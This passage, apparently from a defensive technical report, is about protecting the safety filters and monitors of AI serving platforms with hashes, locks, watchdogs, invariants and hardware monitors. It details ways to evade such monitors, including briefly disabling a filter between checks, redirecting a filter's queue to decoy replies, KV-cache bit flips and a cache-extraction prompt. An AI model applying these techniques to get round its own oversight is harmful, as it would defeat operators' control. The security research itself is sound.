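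With fixed intervals, detection takes longest when the attacker changes a byte at the start of the region just after the checker has read it. The checker reads that byte again one second later and finishes the hash 5 ms after that. By then, about 201 requests have passed through the altered filter, and more may pass before the alarm arrives. The average delay for a lasting change is about half a second, or 100 requests. If the waits between checks are exponentially distributed with the same mean, the average delay doubles to 200 requests, and unless the waits are capped, one case in a hundred would take more than 4.6 seconds. If the operator checked only once a minute, the worst case would be about 12,000 requests.

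A brief alteration is much harder to catch. If an input filter takes 20 ms to judge a prompt, the attacker can disable it, send one forbidden prompt and restore it within that time. Random checks averaging one per second catch this 2% of the time. To catch it half the time, the checker would need to scan about 35 times per second, which would use 17% of its time and 1.7 GB per second of memory bandwidth. An attacker who did this for a hundred prompts would have an 86% chance of being caught even at an average of one check per second.

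Timed checks work better on an output filter that scores every token, because the attacker has to keep the filter disabled for as long as the model is generating the reply. If a reply takes ten seconds, random checks once per second will almost certainly catch the tampering, though perhaps not before most of the reply has been sent.

The 5 ms figure also assumes that hashing keeps up with reading, which it may not. Huang, Kao and colleagues, in *EXIA*, a paper from the 2026 NDSS security conference, built a prototype that hashes data in a protected layer of an AMD server processor. It took 1.51 ms to hash a single 4 KB page. At that speed, 50 MB would take 18 seconds. They identify hashing as the main bottleneck and suggest using several threads or special processor instructions, so a production version could be much faster. But anyone planning a schedule should measure the hash inside the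 isolated environment where it will run. (Model weights can be thousands of times larger than this filter, which is why engineers consider checking only samples of them.)

### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash shows that the memory had the expected contents when it was scanned. The code can still change before the processor uses it, which is known as the time-of-check to time-of-use problem. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon give the example of sensors that report a city's electricity use. If the owner checks them once a day, malware can falsify the readings all day and reinstall the original program just before the check.

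RATA is a small circuit that detects every write to program memory, whether by the processor or through DMA, and records the time of the latest one. Software can't edit this record, and the device includes it in its signed report, so the owner learns how long the program has been in its present state. An attacker who changes the program and then restores it still leaves a recent timestamp. RATA also makes most checks faster, because the device can usually prove that nothing has changed without rehashing the whole program.

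On a server, this shortcut would miss Rowhammer attacks, which alter memory without sending a write to the altered address. The timestamp would stay the same, so the owner would still need an occasional full hash. RATA's prototype runs on a type of microcontroller with about 64 KB of addressable memory. A server would need a similar circuit near its memory controller, and researchers have built prototypes that monitor the memory bus of larger machines.

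The gap gets wider with many machines. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks* (2025) describes how devices in a network receive requests at different times and vary in how long they take to finish their scans. On a platform with a thousand servers, an intruder could perhaps avoid detection by moving to servers that the operator has just checked.

Memory can also change during the scan. Malware might occupy the second half of a region while the checker reads the first half, then copy itself into the first half and restore the second. *ERAMO Effective Remote Attestation through Memory Offloading* warns of malware that relocates like this. Even a legitimate update halfway through a scan can produce a hash that matches neither the old version nor the new one.

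One solution is to freeze the region. VRASED, which RATA builds on, prevents changes to the memory once the scan has started, and its hardware resets the device if it detects a violation of its security rules. However, *IDA* (Arkannezhad, Feng and Sehatbakhsh) criticises earlier schemes of this type for disabling interrupts, the signals by which devices and timers get the processor's attention. A server could probably go without interrupts for 5 ms, but not for the 18 seconds that the slow hash would need.

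Some data can't have a reference hash because it is supposed to change. Hampl (2025), in *Protecting the Kernel via the Arm TrustZone*, analysed real exploits that gain higher privileges on Linux and found that they generally have to modify the same kernel objects, the credentials that record what each process may do. An attacker can thus become root while the kernel's code still matches its hash. On a serving platform, the same applies to a list of accounts exempt from filtering, or to the pointer through which the engine calls the filter.

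A checker can apply rules to such data instead. It might verify that the alarm threshold is no higher than 0.8 and that the pointer leads to the start of the approved filter. But someone has to think of each rule in advance, and the threshold rule would miss a change from the operator's setting of 0.5 to 0.79.

### Two systems in use

Samsung's Periodic Kernel Measurement, for its phones and tablets, uses both hashes and rules. It runs in the secure world of Arm's TrustZone, an area of the processor that the normal operating system can't access. According to Samsung's *Real-time Kernel Protection (RKP)*, last updated in February 2024, the company computes a hash of every page of kernel code and read-only data when it builds the firmware, and signs the list. The device verifies the signature, stores the hashes in the secure world and periodically compares them with the running kernel. It also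 checks whether SE for Android, which restricts what programs can do, is on and is enforcing its rules rather than only logging violations.

The reference hashes are well protected because they come from the build and the kernel can't reach them. The violation reports look less secure. The device sends them to the system logs and the user, and if they pass through the normal operating system, a compromised kernel might be able to suppress them. Samsung acknowledged in a 2016 technical note that periodic checking has limited effectiveness against attacks that hide their traces between checks, so it added real-time protection, which intercepts critical kernel operations and inspects them before they take effect.

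Microsoft's integrity checks for Windows developed in a similar way. The older checker, PatchGuard, periodically looks for forbidden changes to the kernel and crashes the machine if it finds any. But it runs inside the kernel, so a rootkit has the privileges to disable it, and Microsoft relies on making PatchGuard's code hard to find and understand. HyperGuard does a similar job from the secure kernel. Windows Internals' *HyperGuard Secure Kernel Patch Guard Part 1 SKPG Initialization* reports from reverse engineering that HyperGuard doesn't hide its code. HyperGuard also sets its timer to random times so that attackers can't easily avoid the checks, although the article doesn't give the distribution.

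HyperGuard hashes memory one page at a time, which keeps each piece of work short and predictable. Windows Internals' *HyperGuard Secure Kernel Patch Guard Part 2 SKPG Extents*, the next article in the series, explains that HyperGuard accepts a page of the normal kernel only if the page isn't writable. Many of its checks also verify that virtual addresses still lead to the right physical pages, which counters the remapping attack on the checker. For certain operations, such as changes to the processor's control registers, the hypervisor intercepts the operation and HyperGuard examines it immediately instead of waiting for the timer, so the attacker has no gap to exploit.

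HyperGuard computes its reference hashes from the pages in memory during start-up, after the normal kernel has given it a list of regions to protect. If malware changed a page before it was hashed, HyperGuard would treat the altered page as correct, and a malicious kernel could leave a region off the list. Windows depends on secure boot and code signing to prevent both. Samsung instead prepares its hashes before the device is switched on, but has to produce a new signed list for every version of the kernel. An operator who releases new filters through a controlled build could quite easily produce such a list for each release.

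### When no report arrives

An attacker who can't corrupt the checker may still be able to stop it or cut its connection. A watchdog timer guards against this. It is a circuit that counts down and acts if it reaches zero before being reset. Engineers have long used watchdogs to restart computers that hang. But an ordinary watchdog accepts a reset from any software with access to it, so a compromised kernel could keep resetting it forever.

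For an integrity check, the watchdog should accept only an authenticated report. It sends the checker a fresh random number $c$, and the checker replies with its hash $h$ and a tag

$$t = MAC_K(c \,\|\, h).$$

A message authentication code (MAC) is a value that only someone with the secret key $K$ can compute. The watchdog accepts the report if the MAC is valid and $h$ matches the reference. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old report. If no valid report arrives before the deadline, the watchdog fails closed, meaning it stops service by disconnecting the server from the gateway or cutting the server's power.

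The deadline has to be longer than the longest normal wait between checks, which is the main reason to cap random waits. If the waits average one second and never exceed three, the operator might set a deadline of four seconds. An attacker who kills the checker then has up to four seconds of unfiltered service, or 800 requests on the example server.

False alarms cause outages when a watchdog stops any server whose report is late. A thousand servers that each report once per second produce 86.4 million reports a day. If one report in a million is late because a network link is busy, the watchdogs will stop about 86 healthy servers every day. Waiting for two missed reports in a row would reduce this to about one server every 32 years if the delays were independent. The actual reduction would be smaller but still large, because a busy link tends to stay busy and delay many servers' reports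 together.

The operator should be less patient with a wrong hash. Transient tampering typically produces one wrong hash among many correct ones, so a rule that ignores isolated mismatches would miss the attack that random checks are meant to catch. If the checker has read the memory correctly, chance almost never produces a wrong hash, so the operator should investigate even one.

The most damaging false alarms affect every server at once. If the operator installs a new filter everywhere and forgets to update the reference hash, all thousand servers fail their next check and the whole platform stops. Installing releases on a few servers at a time limits the damage. Failing closed also means that a saboteur who can't alter the filter may still be able to shut down the service by blocking the reports. A platform that fails open keeps running, but an attacker can then block the reports first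 and alter the filter afterwards. An operator could reasonably fail closed for agents with access to sensitive systems and fail open for ordinary questions.

### Checking at launch and during execution

Attestation often happens only once, at launch, and covers only the code and data present then. Huang and colleagues point out that the signature remains valid even if an attacker later exploits a bug to corrupt the program's memory. *C-FLAT* raises the same objection and proposes attesting the path a program takes through its code while it runs.

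*EXIA* instead builds on the observation that attacks on memory start with an unintended write. The TEE already stops outsiders from writing to the program's memory directly, so a malicious host has to get its data in as input. *EXIA* hashes every input before the program can use it. On AMD processors, a layer with more privilege than both the program and its operating system copies the input to a page that the host can't change, hashes it there and marks it as ready. The layer adds each input to a chain of hashes like the one in measured boot. The user computes the same chain from the inputs they meant to send. If the host has added, removed, changed or reordered anything, the final hashes differ and the user rejects the answer.

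The layer records each input before the program acts on it, so the first malicious input leaves evidence even if it takes over the program, and attackers have no gap between checks to exploit. The slowdown was small in most of the tests, which used small models. Image classification with AlexNet ran 0.53% to 2.58% slower, depending on how many images it processed at once, and training a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 took 0.47% longer. The smaller LeNet-5 slowed by up to 18.3% when it processed images one at a time.

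The current version works only if the verifier knows all the inputs. That suits a researcher training on a public dataset or a single user with a private program, but not a commercial language model, where the engine mixes prompts from many customers who can't see one another's data. The platform's own gateway could perhaps record the prompts and act as the verifier, but it would then become part of the trusted computing base. *EXIA* also doesn't count a bug triggered by an expected input as an attack. A paying customer who sends a prompt designed to exploit the engine would produce a valid chain.

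Timed checks would still be useful on such a platform. A bit flipped by Rowhammer isn't an input, so it wouldn't change the chain, but a later hash of the program's code could reveal it.

### Judging by the time taken to answer

The checks described so far rely on hardware that the attacker can't control. Other research tries to do without such hardware by using a machine's response time as evidence of its integrity.

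The verifier sends the machine a random number. The machine uses it to pick memory locations in an unpredictable order, mixes their contents into a checksum and returns the result. Malware that has altered the memory can still produce the right checksum if it keeps a copy of the original bytes. But before each read, it has to check whether it altered that location and, if so, read the copy instead. That takes at least one extra instruction, repeated millions of times, and the verifier rejects even a correct checksum if it arrives too late.

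SWATT applies this idea to the entire memory of small embedded devices, but checking all of a large memory this way would take far too long. Pioneer, designed for the Pentium 4 processor, computes the checksum only over a small verification program. Once the check shows that this program is intact, the program can hash whatever else the owner wants to check.

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger et al., 2022) brought the method to NVIDIA's A100 GPU. The verifier runs in a TEE on the host's processor and sends challenges to a program that occupies all 108 of the GPU's multiprocessors, so that malware has no spare capacity to run on. The checksum took 494.1 ms on average, and the researchers set the limit at 496.4 ms. When they added a single do-nothing instruction to the checksum's loop, the fastest run they recorded took 496.6 ms, just over the limit. About 0.5% of honest runs also exceed the limit,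 in which case the verifier repeats the check.

That precise version lacked one of *SAGE*'s defences. An attacker can run an altered copy of the checksum program while reading the original, so *SAGE* is supposed to rewrite some of its instructions on every pass, which slows this attack. On the A100, the program could do this only by overflowing the instruction cache. The GPU then ran at 75% of its peak speed, which gives an attacker unused capacity. Adding an inner loop restored full speed, but the Intel processor with the TEE then needed about 39 minutes to calculate the expected answer. The researchers considered this too long to be practical, but they believe NVIDIA could solve the problem with a small hardware change.

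*SAGE* also assumes that the verifier knows the exact GPU model and clock speed. An unaltered GPU running 0.5% slower than expected would usually fail the check. *SAGE* further assumes that no faster GPU is helping the attacker. Ivanov and colleagues suggest shortening the checksum until the network delay would expose a remote helper. In a data centre, the checksum would have to be very short, because a GPU only 10% faster saves about 45 ms on the tested version, far longer than a message normally takes to cross the building. *SAGE* also trusts the GPU's driver, which runs outside the TEE on a host that the attacker is assumed to control completely. The researchers leave moving the driver into the TEE to future work.

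The method has had critics since long before *SAGE*. El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues objected that software-only techniques lack concrete security guarantees, and proposed adding a minimal amount of hardware. Others doubted that the method could work over a network, where ordinary delays might hide the delay an attacker causes.

Kovah and colleagues at MITRE answered that last doubt with an experiment. They built their own system on Pioneer's design and tested it on 31 office computers. It detected altered code over ten network links, even though the attacker's version took only 1.7% longer on average. This is good evidence that timed checks work on a stable office network with identical machines. It is little evidence that they work against attackers who use virtualisation or the processor's special management mode, which the system didn't yet handle.

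Castelluccia and colleagues had published a subtler attack, which Kovah and colleagues also tried to counter. The malware removes itself before the checksum starts but leaves behind false return addresses, which determine where the processor continues when a function ends. The checksum runs correctly and on time, and when it finishes, the processor jumps back to the malware. An outside tester brought in by MITRE independently found a simpler version. Kovah's team responded by including two levels of return addresses in the checksum. They still thought time-of-check to time-of-use attacks needed broader defences, and said that protecting a program's path of execution would take more work.

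*SAGE* closes part of this gap by building the user's GPU program into the verification program, so that no other program can start between the check and the launch. The guarantee ends when the user's program does, and running another requires a new check. For a large matrix multiplication, the check took about 3.5 times as long as the multiplication. Checking every program would be too slow for a serving engine that launches many short GPU programs for every token, though the engine might run the check at start-up or between long jobs. Ivanov and colleagues present *SAGE* partly as a complement to hardware attestation, which depends on secret keys inside the chip that attackers have sometimes extracted.

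## Which platform components can be locked or hashed

Locks and timed hashes suit the output filter in the earlier examples because its code stays the same for weeks and the operator knows exactly what it should contain. Much of a serving platform doesn't meet both conditions. *When AI joins the party model integrity becomes business continuity*, an article from the IT auditors' association ISACA, counts prompts, search indexes and wrapper code as parts of the model because they can change its output. A platform's components range from keys of a few dozen bytes to a cache of many gigabytes that the engine extends with every token.

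### Four properties that decide the protection

How often a component legitimately changes determines whether a write lock is practical. A lock that lasts until the next restart suits code that operators replace every few weeks, but not data that change while the server is running.

Larger components take longer to hash, but size makes little difference to locking. The example checker takes 5 ms to hash a 50 MB filter and would take 1.6 seconds to hash a 16 GB one.

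Making a reference hash requires knowing the correct contents in advance, which operators do for anything a build produces. While the server runs, the engine also writes some data that then stay fixed, and a checker can hash these as soon as they are written. This hash exposes later changes but not errors that were already in the data.

The last property is whether an attacker can do harm just by reading the component. An attacker who copies a private key doesn't need to alter it, and neither a write lock nor a hash prevents the copying. A checker can add to the risk, because it must read whatever it hashes and so gives attackers another place to steal it from.

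The table applies these properties to nine components. The frequencies and sizes are rough and differ between platforms.

| Component | Legitimate changes | Size | Correct value known in advance? | Harm from reading | Protection that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor code | Every few weeks | Tens of MB | Yes | Small | Write lock and timed hash |
| Thresholds and policy files | Every few days or weeks, sometimes urgently | KB | Yes | Moderate | Signed file, then a lock or hash on the copy in memory |
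| Small models used as filters | Every few weeks | MB to about 16 GB | Yes | Moderate, since attackers can practise on a copy | Lock where the hardware has one, less frequent hash |
| Engine and GPU library code | Every few weeks | Up to several GB | Yes, except for code compiled at runtime | Small | Write lock and timed hash |
| System prompts | Every few days or weeks | KB | Yes | Depends on the operator | Signed file and a hash at the point of use |
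| Credentials and private keys | Hours to years | Bytes to KB | Yes, but copies are dangerous | Severe | Security chip or TEE, with a log of each use |
| Logs | Constant additions, no edits | Grows without limit | No | Severe | Append-only structure, encryption |
| Scheduler queues and routing tables | Many times a second | KB to MB | No | Moderate | Invariants, comparison with a separate record |
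| KV cache | Every token, but finished blocks never change | Many GB | Only after the engine finishes a block | Severe | TEE or encryption, plus hashes of finished blocks |

### Components with a known correct value

Monitor code is the easiest component to protect because the operator can lock it after start-up and hash it every second. The remaining weak points are mostly in the data the code uses.

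Thresholds and policy files are small, so hashing them takes very little computation, but the hash doesn't protect the copies and cached decisions that programs derive from them. *An Architecture for Specification-Based Detection of Semantic Integrity Violations*, by Petroni, Fraser and colleagues, gives an example from SELinux, a part of Linux that restricts what each program may do. Its rules rarely change, so an ordinary hash can protect them. To save time, SELinux also caches its recent decisions, and these entries change as programs run. An attacker who controls the kernel can insert an entry that grants a forbidden permission and switches off the logging for it. SELinux checks the cache first, so the false entry overrides the rules even though they still match their hash. A gateway that caches which accounts are exempt from filtering would have the same weakness.

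The small models used as filters aren't always small. Llama Guard 3, an open filter model from Meta, has 8 billion parameters, which take up about 16 GB at two bytes each. Hashing it once a minute would occupy the example checker 2.7% of the time, if the hashing keeps up and the checker can read the memory of the GPU that runs the model. (The main model's weights are similar but often far larger.)

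Engine code and GPU libraries also come from a build, but GPU code compiled at runtime has no reference hash unless the same compiler always produces identical output. An operator could instead compile that code beforehand for each type of GPU, sign the result and turn off runtime compilation. GPU libraries are as important to protect as the engine, because an altered library can change the model's answers even when the weights are intact.

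A system prompt is the operator's standing instruction to the model, which the platform places before the user's text. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up South African race relations in unrelated conversations. xAI's statement, in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt at 3:15 a.m. that circumvented its code review. xAI then began publishing its prompts on GitHub. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that xAI had blamed an unauthorized change for another episode that February. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on secret changes to AI models, describe a subtler risk, that a malicious system prompt could contain the password that activates a backdoor.

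The hash of a prompt is most useful if the checker computes it where the engine uses the text, since an attacker may leave the approved file alone and substitute another text later. vLLM already hashes the tokens of each prompt in a chain of blocks. An operator could compute the expected chain for the approved prompt and compare it with vLLM's, but the comparison would have to run somewhere a compromised engine can't reach.

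Keeping private keys and passwords secret matters more than locking them. Even if a security chip never releases a signing key, an intruder on the server may still be able to request signatures from the chip. Operators therefore also need a record of each use, and *AI Identity* (2026) describes audit trails that record agents' actions and credential use. Anyone may read a public key, but an attacker who replaces one can make the platform accept the attacker's signature, so public keys belong in locked memory.

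### An intact filter with the wrong input

Suppose the engine writes each finished reply into a queue in main memory. The output filter reads the reply there and sends its decision to the gateway, which releases reply 5,017 when it receives an approval for that number. The hardware locks the filter's code and threshold, and a checker hashes both about once a second.

An attacker who controls the kernel leaves all of that alone and changes the address where the filter looks for its queue. The new address points to a second queue, which the attacker fills with old, harmless replies numbered to match the real ones. For example, the filter checks a cake recipe numbered 5,017 and approves it, and the gateway then releases the real reply 5,017, which the filter never checked.

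Every hash matches, and the filter is processing replies on schedule. The queue can stay in one place until a restart, so the operator could lock its address, which would block this version of the attack. But the attacker could then overwrite each reply inside the queue just before the filter reads it. The operator can't lock the queue's contents, because the engine writes 200 replies a second to it, and can't check them against a reference hash, because none exists for newly generated text. Requiring the filter to judge as many replies as the engine produces doesn't help either, because the attacker supplies one false reply for each real one.

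A signed message solves the problem by tying the verdict to the text. For reply number $n$ with text $r$ and verdict $v$, the filter sends the tag

$$t = MAC_K(n \,\|\, H(r) \,\|\, v).$$

The gateway hashes the reply it is about to release and recomputes the tag. For number 5,017, the gateway hashes the real reply but the filter hashed the recipe, so the tags differ and the gateway blocks the reply. The attacker must not be able to read the key $K$, so the filter has to run in a TEE or on separate hardware. The gateway has to be on another machine and be the only route out, or the attacker could send replies around it.

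*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for a different threat, a developer who falsely claims to run a filter. The filter and the agent run in a TEE on Amazon's cloud, and the hardware signs a statement containing a hash of the filter program and a hash of the user's input and the reply. Verification failed in all 10 trials with a changed line of filter code, all 100 with a changed byte in the statement and all 100 with a changed reply.

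Producing each signed statement took about 98 ms, and running the filters and generating replies took 25% to 38% longer inside the TEE than outside it. At 200 replies a second, producing the statements alone would take nearly 20 seconds of work every second. A busy platform would probably attest the filter once, give it a key, and authenticate each verdict with a MAC, which takes much less compute.

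### Rules for data that keep changing

Petroni and colleagues wrote invariants for the kernel, meaning rules that hold however often its data change. Linux keeps one list of all running programs for administrators' tools and separate lists for deciding which program runs next. An attacker can hide a program by changing two pointers so that the first list skips it. The program keeps running, but the unmodified tools don't show it because their input is false, as with the redirected queue. A monitor outside the kernel can check the lists for a program that is due to run but missing from the first one. In tests, the researchers' monitor detected both this attack and the false SELinux entry.

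Such rules may need revision when the kernel changes. Petroni and Hicks, in *Automated Detection of Persistent Kernel Control-Flow Attacks*, looked for a more general rule by checking control flow, the order in which a program's instructions run. At each check, their monitor verified the kernel's code, then followed pointers through the kernel's memory to find the addresses of functions it might call later. The monitor then verified that each address led to approved code. On a serving platform, a check like this could catch an attacker who replaces the pointer to the filter.

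Petroni and Hicks analysed 25 Linux rootkits and found that 24 made lasting changes to control flow. Their monitor detected 17 of the 18 they could install for testing, with negligible overhead at one check per second on a multi-core machine. The rootkit it missed hides a program by removing it from the list administrators see, which is the case that Petroni and colleagues' invariant covers. These were the rootkits of 2007, whose writers had little reason to avoid such checks. Petroni and Hicks warned that repeated transient tampering could evade their monitor.

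### Logs that only grow

Each request adds to a log without changing earlier entries, so the server can link the entries in a hash chain like the one in measured boot. An attacker who controls the server can still edit an old entry and recompute all the values after it. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording what AI agents do, traces how researchers addressed this problem. Schneier and Kelsey used keys that change after each entry. In such a scheme, the server signs an entry with a secret key, derives the next key from it with a one-way function and erases the old one. An intruder who gains control at entry 1,000 can forge entries from then on but can't rewrite the first 999 unnoticed.

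Later designs arrange the hashes in a tree, so a short proof can show that an entry is in the log or that a newer log still contains an older one. A tree for 80 million entries has about 27 levels, and *Right to History* (2026), which proposes such logs for AI agents, cites a proof size of 3 KB for a log that long. Browsers already rely on public logs of this type for the certificates that identify websites.

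The operator of a log may want to hide something in it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log kept within the operator's own trust domain still requires trusting the operator, who could rebuild the whole log and present the new version as the original. Sending the latest hash to an outside timestamping service every minute would limit this to the last minute's entries and would reveal whether someone had cut off the end of the log. No log of this kind can show that an entry was true when the server wrote it, or that the server recorded everything. Conversation logs also need encryption to protect users' privacy.

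### The scheduler, routing tables and KV cache

In August 2025, a fault at Anthropic sent some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to the load balancing. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message misrouted. The fault was accidental, but an attacker who altered a routing table could produce the same symptoms, and in either case a hash of the weights would still match. Checking an invariant such as "short requests go only to servers for short requests" could have caught the error at the first misrouted request.

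The KV cache has a similar table. vLLM stores the cache in blocks of 16 tokens, and a block table records which blocks belong to which request. *BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) showed that flipping one bit in this table can point one customer's request at another customer's blocks, even though the weights, prompts and cached values remain intact. Changing the attacker's own entry can reveal the victim's text in the attacker's reply, while changing the victim's entry makes the attacker's text shape the victim's answer. In 248 medical scenarios, between 5.2% and 41.1% of the altered answers recommended less urgent care while still appearing to fit the patient's question, depending on the model and the AI judge.

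Wang and colleagues also carried out the attack with real Rowhammer flips on a desktop processor. They altered the victim's answer in 8 of 10 attempts and disclosed the victim's text in 3 of 10, with a 90-minute limit per attempt. They paused the engine while they hammered and used a kernel module to move the table onto vulnerable memory, which made the attack easier than it would be on a working GPU server.

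The defence enforces an invariant that each table entry must match the scheduler's own record of the blocks it assigned. The engine checks this before using an entry. The developers of vLLM and of Sonar, an engine based on it, wrote patches that add this check, and both rejected all the corrupted entries in the researchers' tests, though they slowed the engines. The check works against a stray bit flip because the attacker would have to alter both copies to match. It probably wouldn't stop someone who controls the host's kernel and can write to both.

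vLLM can hash cached values because it never rewrites a finished block. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, studied blocks that many requests share because they begin with the same system prompt. They flipped single bits in software and found that flips in 13 of the 16 bit positions in a stored number almost always left the output coherent but often changed it. The damage persisted for every later request they sent. They then had vLLM hash each shared block when it was complete and check the hash whenever a request reused the block. This caught all 120 injected errors, with no false alarms. The check would miss a bit that flips after it runs but before the GPU reads the block.

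They measured no loss of speed, but they sent requests one at a time on a machine whose processor and GPU share memory. On a server with separate GPU memory, checking each block would require copying about 2.25 MiB to the processor. Their test prompt fills six shared blocks, so 200 requests a second would move about 2.8 GB per second. At the same rate, a system prompt of 10,000 tokens would fill 625 blocks and require nearly 300 GB per second, far too much. A real platform would have to compute the hashes on the GPU, as Yamamoto and Matsuura suggest for a different reason, or check shared blocks on a timer instead of at every use. When they offered a patch in April 2026, vLLM's maintainers declined it because they thought the attack implausible in current deployments, but the project confirmed BlockJack as a vulnerability five months later.

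Hashing the cache does not keep its contents confidential. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) describes three ways to recover a user's text from a stolen cache. An attacker who has the weights can work backwards from the stored values to the text, or compute caches for guessed texts until one matches. An attacker can also append an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content" and let the model continue. A platform that copies cache blocks to the processor for hashing therefore needs protected memory there too.

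### A matching hash doesn't mean a good filter

A hash can show that the running filter is the one the operator approved, but that filter may still judge badly. Jin and colleagues' system caught every act of tampering they tried, yet the filter it protected, Llama Guard 3, found only 54% of the unsafe content in their test, and about four in ten of its alarms were false. Jin and colleagues warn against presenting proof that a filter ran as proof of safety. Their method also requires the filter to be public, so a dishonest developer can keep testing against it until something gets through.

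Many problems come from approved changes rather than attackers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in spring 2026 to a lower default setting for reasoning effort, a bug in the code that clears old reasoning, and a new system prompt line that limited reply length. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. The new line had gone through weeks of internal testing before a broader evaluation showed a 3% drop in quality on one test. Two of the 2025 faults also came from approved changes, one a faulty server setting that Anthropic deployed and the other new code that triggered a hidden compiler bug. In all these cases, the running software would have matched reference hashes taken from the release. A model poisoned during training would also match its hash.

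The hash is still useful because, if the operator has measured how much a particular version of the filter catches, a matching hash shows that the running filter is that version. The surrounding software has to match too. Anthropic serves Claude on three types of chip, and the compiler bug arose on only one of them, Google's TPUs. The operator should therefore record the hashes of the engine, libraries and settings with the test result.

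Operators can also test a filter while it is in service. Banerjee and Aarne recommend planting known malicious samples to see whether training-data filters catch them. The same method could work on an output filter, and it would expose the redirected queue. If the engine emitted a forbidden test reply and the attacker substituted a recipe, the filter would approve the recipe, and that approval would alert the operator. The test replies would have to look like ordinary traffic, because an attacker who recognised them could pass them to the filter unchanged and replace only the other replies.

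### Who may approve a new version

Every lock and reference hash depends on whoever approves the contents. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorize each new model before it enters production, and that someone independent verify that the deployed model matches the authorized one. Logs should record who approved the deployment, what tests they ran and how the model is supposed to behave. After deployment, the operator should periodically compare the served model with its reference hash, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. Banerjee and Aarne also want several people to approve updates to the filters that screen training data, and a tamper-proof log of those updates. They propose that NIST, the US standards institute, write voluntary standards that include proving to users which model and system prompt they are dealing with.

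The Grok incident suggests that a written rule isn't enough, because xAI had a review process and someone bypassed it. A platform could enforce the rule in its start-up code by refusing to load any model, filter or prompt without valid signatures from two people, each with a key on a separate device. An attacker with one stolen account then couldn't change these components. The signature check wouldn't have stopped Anthropic's faulty releases, which the company had reviewed and meant to ship.

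Requiring several people to approve a change also slows urgent fixes, and Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of their measures reduce productivity enough to discourage companies from adopting them. An operator could reduce the delay by having the approvers sign a stricter fallback configuration in advance, so that one engineer can switch to it at night. Loosening the filter would still require two people. Executives are harder to constrain because, as Banerjee and Aarne observe, they can often override security controls and influence the reviews. If the platform must have an override, each use should at least leave an entry in a log that the executives don't control.

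## Experiments with monitors that run on separate hardware

The locks, hashes and invariants described so far must be enforced or checked somewhere that an attacker with kernel privileges can't reach. Researchers have been building such isolated environments since the early 2000s, first on add-in cards, then on the memory bus and on reserved processor cores, and recently inside AI chips. Most of the prototypes are small, and some designs exist only in simulation or on paper.

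### Copilot's add-in card

For Copilot, Petroni and colleagues plugged a circuit board with its own processor and memory into a desktop PC that they had set up as a server. The board read the PC's main memory by DMA, without involving the PC's kernel, and reported to a laptop over a separate cable. The laptop could also poll the board, so an administrator would notice if an intruder had switched off the PC or trapped it in a cycle of resets. (NVIDIA's DOCA Argus now does something similar from a DPU.)

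Copilot hashed the code of the kernel and its loaded modules. It also hashed the system call table, which holds the addresses of the functions that programs use to request services from the kernel. Most rootkits of the time replaced addresses in that table, for example to hide an intruder's files. In tests with 12 public rootkits, Copilot detected each within 30 seconds of its installation.

The default interval between checks was also 30 seconds. At that interval, a web server on the PC lost 0.84% of its throughput. It lost 3.8% with a check every 5 seconds and 13.5% when the board checked continuously, probably because the board and the server competed for memory and the bus.

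Copilot's 30-second interval between checks was short enough to detect the intruders that Petroni and colleagues had in mind, who install a rootkit and return days or weeks later. But if an attacker disabled a filter for 20 ms at a random moment to let one prompt through, Copilot would catch this about once in 1,500 attempts.

Copilot also could not pause the processor or use the kernel's locks, which stop two programs from changing the same data at once. It could therefore read a list halfway through an update and find it inconsistent. It could reread data that rarely change, but the list of running programs changes too fast for that.

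Later researchers looked for a monitor that didn't need an extra card. In *A Coprocessor-Based Introspection Framework Via Intel Management Engine*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues used a coprocessor that Intel already builds into its systems.

### Vigilare and KI-Mon on the memory bus

Snapshots can miss transient tampering. Vigilare, by Moon and colleagues, instead monitors the traffic between the processor and memory and detects any write to a protected region. It can't read the value written. This is enough to protect kernel code, which shouldn't change at all, but not data that the kernel legitimately changes.

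*KI-Mon* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2013) added a check on the value being written. Its circuit copies all bus traffic and ignores reads, writes outside the monitored regions, and writes of values on a short whitelist. It passes the remaining writes to a separate processor, which can fetch more of the host's memory by DMA to investigate.

A whitelist is enough for many function pointers, because each should only ever lead to one of a few known functions. Hidden modules are harder. Many rootkits load as a kernel module and immediately remove themselves from the list of modules, but the kernel also removes a module from the list when it unloads one normally. KI-Mon distinguishes the two cases like this:

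1. When a new module joins the list, the monitor hashes its code.
2. After 30 ms, the monitor looks for the module in the list.
3. If the module is missing, the monitor checks whether the kernel's page tables still map the module's memory. A normal unloading removes the mapping.
4. If the mapping is still there, the monitor hashes the memory again. The same hash means that the code is still loaded, so the rootkit is hiding.

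These steps took about 15 ms of the monitor's processor time. Lee and colleagues then ran the attack 100 times against KI-Mon and against a monitor that only took snapshots. The snapshot monitor caught 4 attacks at 1,000 snapshots per second and 70 at its fastest possible rate, over 10,000 per second. KI-Mon caught all 100. If the attacks came at random moments, the 4% detection rate implies that each one changed the start of the list for only about 40 microseconds. Snapshots less than a millisecond apart also used more than 20% of the host's memory bandwidth, while KI-Mon's processor stayed idle until a suspicious write arrived.

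The experiment shows why watching writes is better than polling, but the conditions were favourable. The host had a 50 MHz processor and 64 MB of memory, and the researchers built it together with the monitor on an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip. They could therefore tap the bus directly below the processor's first-level cache, where every write appeared immediately. Someone adding a monitor to a finished server can't choose where to put the tap. A tap outside larger caches could miss a value that the attacker had already changed back, because those caches usually hold written data for a while.

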